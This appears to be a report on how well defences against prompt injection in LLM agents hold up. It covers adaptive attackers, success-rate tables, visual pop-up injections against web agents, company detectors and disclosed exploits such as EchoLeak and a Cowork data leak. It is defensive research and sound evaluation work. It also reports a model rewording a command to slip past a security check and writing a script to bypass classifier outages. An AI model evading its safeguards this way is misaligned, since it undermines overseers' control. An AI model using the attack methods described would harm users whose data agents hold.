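An adaptive test can prove that a defence is beatable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the defence is strong, because the attacker may have been too weak. A good adaptive attacker should never do worse than a fixed one, because it can fall back on the fixed attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the adaptive attacker did worse against Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls by policy and doesn't look for injected text. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% with it after the testers adapted them by hand. The adapted attack seems to have been weaker than the standard one, so its low success rate adds little to the evidence for Progent. AlignSentinel's adaptive test had a similar problem, because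 its altered injections worked less often than the originals even without a defence.

### Knowledge, feedback and budget

The success rate of an adaptive attack is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the target's weights, those who see its output probabilities, and those who see only its final output. For a detector, the equivalents are its weights, its score and its verdict. The number of attempts matters just as much. The optimisation algorithms used against DataSentinel and AlignSentinel had access to the models' internals but ran for only 50 steps.

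Google DeepMind's test of its own Gemini models shows how far the result can depend on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent uses tools for a user. The attacker, itself a group of language-model agents, tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool with exactly the right inputs. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

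| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 queries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have looked perfectly robust if it had been tested against only the weaker attacker. A fixed test would have been nearly as reassuring, because attacks that people wrote for a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* makes the general point that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

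Feedback made a smaller difference. When a third attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read the target's reasoning, its success rate against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries rose from 0% to 8%. Memory mattered more than feedback, as the strongest attacker's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 65% to 95% when it could carry over lessons from scenarios it had already broken. Tests that make the attacker start afresh each time miss this effect, even though a real attacker has no reason to discard what it has learned.

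Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and other defences outside the model, so these figures measure the model alone. Most of the attacker's goals were also harmless, so the model could not rely on recognising a dangerous action. In a separate test with those defences on, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The scenarios, attacker and query limit all differed from those in the first test, so the low success rate can't be attributed to the defences.

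Reports should also state the attacker's goal, because success rates can vary with it. In the adaptive part of BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded on 41% of the tasks that only required changing the agent's answer, and on 8% of those that required making the agent change something, such as a file. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%.

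### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 63% for 100 attempts and 87% for 200. A success rate that looks negligible for one attempt can therefore be serious if the attacker can easily make many attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 tasks, and the attack always succeeds on one of them and never on the other 99. A hundred attempts at each task would still break only that one. When CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%.

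Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported from the model's February 2026 system card, follow the same pattern. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts a success rate of over 99% after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. In a restricted coding environment, no attack had succeeded after 200 attempts.

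Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their success rate above what independent attempts would achieve. Chen and colleagues' figures show both effects. Against GPT-5.5, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded on 27% of tasks after 64 tries, but the adapting attacker succeeded on 65%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks, which would give 73% after 64 independent tries. The adapting attacker reached only 31%, presumably because on many tasks no revision worked.

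Attacks on different models don't succeed or fail independently. Chen and colleagues' attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, about nine in ten of the tasks on which it beat Claude Sonnet 5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and successfully attacked each of 13 models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. CAISI suggests that the models may share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

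### Visual injection against web agents

Most of the defences in these tests read text. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for agents that look at screenshots. The injections were ordinary-looking pop-ups that led to a download or page under the attacker's control. Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of agent, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. A browser-use agent gets a screenshot and a list of the page's interactive elements, while a computer-use agent gets only the screenshot. The defences fall into three classes:

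- Content detectors look for an injection in the screenshot or the page's text.
- Action guards check whether each action the agent proposes fits the user's task.
- Prompt-level defences add warnings or worked examples to the agent's instructions.

The fixed test used 180 pages for each kind of agent. In the adaptive test, the attacker had a description of the defence and feedback from it or from the agent, but no access to weights. The attacker could try at most ten versions of each page, including the original. Zhang and colleagues then ran the selected version three more times, which guards against counting a lucky attempt. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into the false login form or granted permission before the defence intervened.

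| Defence | Class | Browser-use agent, fixed → adapted | Computer-use agent, fixed → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD (larger version) | Content detector | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Content detector | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction | Action guard | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Prompt-level | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | | 81.4% → 92.0% | 78.2% → 91.9% |

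Without a defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 89.3% of the time on the browser-use agent and 92.0% on the computer-use agent. Most of the defences had therefore failed before the attacker adapted. No attacks from an older benchmark whose pop-ups stated their purpose openly had succeeded against the larger WARD model, so changing the fixed set of attacks affected WARD far more than letting the attacker adapt.

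Adaptation mattered most for the few defences that had seemed to work. SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages partly by accident, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on the general complexity of the image. It still prevented an estimated sixth to a fifth of the adapted attacks. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so this estimate uses as its baseline a detector that appears never to have raised an alarm, against which the adapted attacks succeeded 95.6% and 96.9% of the time.

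The attacks also worked on other models. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had succeeded in at least two of three runs and tested them, unchanged, on agents built on two other models with the same defences. Average success was between 84% and 95%, and every combination of agent and defence was above 80%. Removing the defence usually changed the rate by only a few percentage points, so the defences did little to stop the attacks. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack without querying the target.

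Zhang and colleagues measured disruption to normal use in 60 harmless runs for each kind of agent. None of the content detectors raised an alarm. DeAction interrupted 43 of the 60 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of the 60 with the computer-use agent. The runs covered only 20 different pages, though, and a detector that flagged one harmless page in twenty would have had a 36% chance of flagging none of the 20.

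Retraining the larger WARD model on the benchmark's attack pages reduced the success of the fixed attacks to zero. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% with the browser-use agent and to 38.9% with the computer-use agent, which suggests it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. Zhang and colleagues don't report letting the attacker adapt to the retrained detector. They state their success rates are not upper limits, since ten rounds is a small budget.

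### The attacker's costs

Defenders of detectors can reply that a detector can be useful without being unbeatable, since it may stop common attacks and make others harder to carry out. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block some unsophisticated attacks. They also gave their attackers ample computing power because they were studying whether defences could be broken, not how hard it was, so their results leave open how much harder detectors make an attack.

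Anthropic's figures partly support the reply. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts on the graphical interface was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without them. Biswas provides evidence against the reply. After an attacker without access to the detectors' weights used automated rewriting on the attacks, ProtectAI's second detector and Prompt Guard 2 missed almost all of them. In one group of 13 attacks that had all worked on the model, nine still worked after rewriting and got past ProtectAI's detector with a confident "benign" score. With so few attacks, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 92%.

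How much a detector helps against common attacks depends on the backend model. The injections in Chen and colleagues' benchmark rarely succeeded when replayed unchanged, so a detector had few successful attacks to prevent. The same injections worked far more often on the two small models in Biswas's earlier test, where a detector could have prevented many more.

How much a detector hinders an attacker also depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of raising an alarm, a 1% chance of evading the detector and succeeding, and a 9% chance of evading it and failing. If alarms have no consequences, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average, which would cost $1 at a cent each. If the operator shuts the attacker out at the first alarm, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or 1.1%. With ten accounts, it rises to about 10%. These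 odds assume that the attacker has to practise on the real system. An attacker who can practise on a private copy, or on a similar agent, may arrive with an attack that already works.

To test the reply, a developer could run the same attacker on the same tasks with and without the detector, then publish the number of attempts and the money spent before each first success, along with the detector's false positive rate. CoDeL's 48 rewritten scenarios can't provide these figures, because nobody revised them in response to each defence. Operators would also need records that link attempts by the same attacker, to find out how many attackers give up after an alarm and how many return with a revised attack.

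## Evidence from detectors in use

Products usually combine a detector with other safeguards, so an attack success rate for a whole product doesn't show how much the detector contributes. Anthropic separates some of these effects in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its 1 September 2026 report on tests of the model. The card gives success rates for the same attacks with Anthropic's injection detectors on and off.

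### What five companies scan

Many of Anthropic's products use detectors that the company calls prompt injection probes. They inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. "Probe" often means a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, as in Fomin's tests, but Anthropic describes only what its probes inspect, not how they work. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers scan all untrusted content entering the model's context and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find an attack. That content can include text, images and interface elements, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

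A second classifier checks the agent's tool calls before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. It is part of auto mode, now the default permission setting in the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat the probes and this classifier independently. If each missed 10% of attacks, the share getting past both would be 1% if their misses were unrelated and 10% if they missed the same attacks. Anthropic tested the second classifier only in combination with the probes, so its results don't show how much the misses overlap.

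Checking actions can also catch problems that originate with the model itself. During Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, auto mode blocked a command that the model had reworded so that a malfunctioning security check wouldn't recognise it. No injected text was involved, so scanning incoming content could not have helped. However, the classifier is not always running, and during one outage a near-final version of the model wrote a script to work around future outages.

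Anthropic also limits what an agent can reach. It explained in a May 2026 engineering post that classifiers and probes affect only what an agent tends to do, whereas a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) sets a hard boundary. For example, an attacker can't steal a password from a sandbox if the password was never stored there.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (July 2025) describes a similar mixture of defences. Microsoft hardens system prompts, marks untrusted text for the model (a technique called spotlighting), and uses a detector called Prompt Shields and a system called FIDES. Prompt Shields scans users' prompts and outside documents, and it connects to Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's security monitoring service, so that alerts can reach a customer's security staff. FIDES tracks which data came from untrusted sources and restricts what an agent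 may do with it, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

Google described its safeguards for Gemini in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025). Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and Gemini ignores the ones they detect. The software also removes suspicious links from answers, asks the user to confirm risky actions, and notifies the user after blocking an attack. In December 2025, Google announced a separate model for the agent in its Chrome browser. The model compares each action the agent proposes with the user's goal and can block the action. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, which makes it harder for text on the page to mislead it.

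Meta's production system pairs Prompt Guard 2 with the experimental auditor that reads an agent's reasoning. In October 2025, Meta also published a design rule that doesn't depend on detection. Under the rule, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

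OpenAI trains the agent in its Atlas browser on injections found by an automated attacker. The agent also asks for confirmation before consequential steps such as sending an email. But OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Two hundred attempts at a coding agent

The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models as coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each. These are Anthropic's figures for the stronger of two versions of Shade. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

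| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios broken at least once (of 40), without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 56.9% → 12.8% | 38 → 36 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 86.9% → 34.1% | 40 → 39 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 90.9% → 18.2% | 40 → 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 19.5% → 15.8% | 36 → 35 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40.3% → 37.5% | 40 → 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by 78%, so the attacker needed about eight attempts per success on average instead of two. With 200 attempts available, it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes also cut the weaker version of Shade's success rate by 78%, from 9.3% of attempts to 2.1%, but in that test the number of broken scenarios fell from 31 to 18. The same proportional reduction protects many more scenarios when the attacker rarely succeeds even without probes.

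The probes' contribution varied far more between models. They cut successful attempts by 80% for Opus 5, but by 19% for Sonnet 5 with thinking and 7% without it. The attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may be the ones the probes often miss, or the probes may work less well alongside that model. Either way, the reduction measured on one backend model is a poor estimate of the reduction on another.

This comparison gives an operator some of the information needed to judge how much a detector hinders an attacker, but it leaves out the attacker's spending and the probes' false positive rate. The attacker had trained against earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't report training it to evade the probes. An attacker trained against the probes might do better.

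Anthropic considers the test highly permissive because real attackers usually can't train on the exact scenario they will attack, and repeated attempts make attackers easier to notice. The 12.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often attacks on customers succeed.

### A safeguard that changes the model

Even the results without probes include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as well as Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs other classifiers to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking or biological weapons, and when the hacking classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was on Opus 4.8.

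With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 64% of requests and Fable 5.1 answered 2,826. No attack succeeded in the requests that Fable 5.1 answered, so the overall success rate of 56.9% implies that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 89% of the time. With the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of requests, and again no attack succeeded in the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

The hacking classifier sent the attacks that looked most like hacking to the older model, and those may also have been the most effective. Fable 5.1's results therefore don't show that it resists Shade completely. To test that, Anthropic would have to run all the attacks on Fable 5.1 with the fallback disabled. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, so their tests reflect what customers experience but can't isolate the newest model.

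The fallback can therefore make an agent less resistant to injection while reducing another kind of misuse. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and is working on how its classifiers interact. The effect also varies. In a separate test on a fixed set of attacks, the success rates were practically equal, at one in 1,653 attempts when a fallback model answered and four in 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did.

### Agents that use a screen or a browser

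The probes made much less difference for agents that operate a graphical interface. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, two of its 2,800 attempts succeeded without probes, and the success rate was the same with them. The rate also stayed the same against Opus 5 with thinking, at 0.18%, and fell only from 2.5% to 1.9% against Fable 5. It fell by a large amount only against Sonnet 5 without thinking, from 4.9% to 1.0%.

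So few attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 that the test could hardly have shown a benefit from the probes. Fable 5 is more informative because about 70 attacks succeeded against it, which left plenty for a detector to prevent. The probes may have more trouble with injections in screenshots, as most of the detectors in Zhang and colleagues' test did, but Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

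Anthropic ran the browser test itself, using 110 environments with ten attempts at each. It compared its Cowork assistant with no safeguards and with auto mode:

| Model, with thinking | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% of attempts, 7 scenarios | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% of attempts, 18 scenarios | 0.09% of attempts, 1 scenario |

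Auto mode includes both the probes and the check on actions, so the test doesn't show how much each contributes. The test also overstates what a customer gains by turning on auto mode, because Cowork always runs the probes and the first column describes a product that nobody can use.

Attacks on Fable 5.1 also succeeded more often when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, took over. This happened in 11% of attempts, or about 121 of 1,100, and 20 of those succeeded (about 17%). Of the roughly 924 attempts without any fallback, eight succeeded (0.9%). The attempts that triggered the fallback may have differed in other ways, however.

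The attacks succeeded in none of the 110 scenarios. This is a strong result for these attacks, but up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and reused them without revising them to get past auto mode. The test therefore resembles a fixed collection of attacks more than an adaptive evaluation.

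### Comparing companies and successive reports

Anthropic's system card also compares models from several companies on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. The benchmark replays 1,804 attacks from public contests in 37 scenarios. After 15 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. It was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

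Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection detectors, so their results measure the resistance of the models themselves, including fallbacks. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had such detectors. If some did, those models would be less resistant on their own than in these results. The comparison provides no evidence about how well any company's detector works.

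Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on many of the models in its contests, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of contest entries. Models targeted in the contests tend to do worse on it because contestants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models are tested on attacks designed for other models.

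Changes to the benchmark also affect the results. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 system card gave the model's rate as 4.8%, but its test covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks and used the fallback. A customer who read only the two figures might think Opus 5 had become less secure.

The Decoder also reported that no browser attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, and suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem. In the later test with 110 environments, attacks succeeded in seven when the safeguards were off and in none with auto mode.

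Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Separately, Anthropic cautions that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

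### Attacks on deployed assistants

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past a classifier Microsoft was running to detect injections in outside content. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said that no customers had been affected.

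EchoLeak worked because the classifier missed the injection, Copilot could access confidential data and send it out, and other safeguards failed to block that route. An assistant with the same classifier but no way to send data out could still have followed the injected instruction without leaking anything to the attacker.

A demonstration against Claude Cowork exposed a similar weakness in a sandbox. According to VentureBeat, the security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with Shi and colleagues' detector, put an injection in a file that Cowork could read. Cowork then sent private data to an address on the sandbox's list of approved destinations. The attack worked on Claude Haiku and on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. VentureBeat doesn't say whether an injection classifier was running, so the case is stronger evidence about the sandbox than about detection.

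According to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, Anthropic's May 2026 account of its safeguards reports several security incidents, including data leaving through approved domains. A list of approved destinations is a hard limit, but if it is set so loosely that an attacker can receive data through an approved service, it doesn't prevent the theft.

Users are a poor safeguard against attacks that detectors miss. VentureBeat quotes Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, as objecting to advice that people without programming experience should watch for suspicious actions by Cowork. They would have to notice an unusual action among many ordinary ones and know why it was dangerous.

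### Official advice

In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of injection instead of expecting to eliminate it. Detection can help reduce the likelihood. To reduce the impact, he recommends ordinary software controls that limit what the system can do, however the model behaves. For example, an assistant should lose access to its privileged tools while it reads an email from an outsider.

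He also recommends monitoring for signs of an attack in progress, such as failed tool calls. Attackers often need several attempts to refine an injection, so even an alarm about a failed attempt is useful. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

This advice fits what the companies do better than it fits some of their headlines. Microsoft's FIDES, Meta's rule about three abilities and Anthropic's sandboxes are all based on the assumption that some injections will get past both the detector and the model.

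### Attacks that nobody counts

Companies can review the alarms their detectors raise and work out how many were real, but they can't review the attacks that raised no alarm. A steady number of alarms can hide a failing detector. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks in one month. Attackers then find a better method, and a few months later the detector catches 900 of 2,000. The number of confirmed attacks hasn't changed, but the number missed has risen from 100 to 1,100.

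Checking a random sample of unflagged inputs could in principle reveal missed attacks, but attacks are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged inputs to find one missed attack, and they might not recognise it. An operator can instead send known injections through the live system and count how many the detector catches. This measures recall in realistic conditions, but only for attacks the operator has thought of.

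The same difficulty affects reported rates of behaviour. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it checked. An automated system did the checking, so the figure includes only the cases it detected, and the true rate depends on how many it missed. Similarly, Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is reliable only if its records would have revealed an attack.

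Publicly known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Outside researchers found both EchoLeak and the Cowork weakness, and had reason to publicise them. A criminal with a working attack would keep it secret, and a company that discovered a theft might disclose only what the law required. Researchers also concentrate on well-known products, so a lack of reports about a lesser-known assistant may mean only that few people have examined it.

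Companies decide which tests to publish and can make mistakes in those they publish. Gray Swan, which ran tests for Anthropic's earlier system cards, checked its own work and found that some results were wrongly labeled "without thinking." A change in Anthropic's default settings had turned thinking on for those runs. Customers reading the earlier cards could not have noticed the mistake. Anthropic corrected the results in the Fable 5.1 system card.
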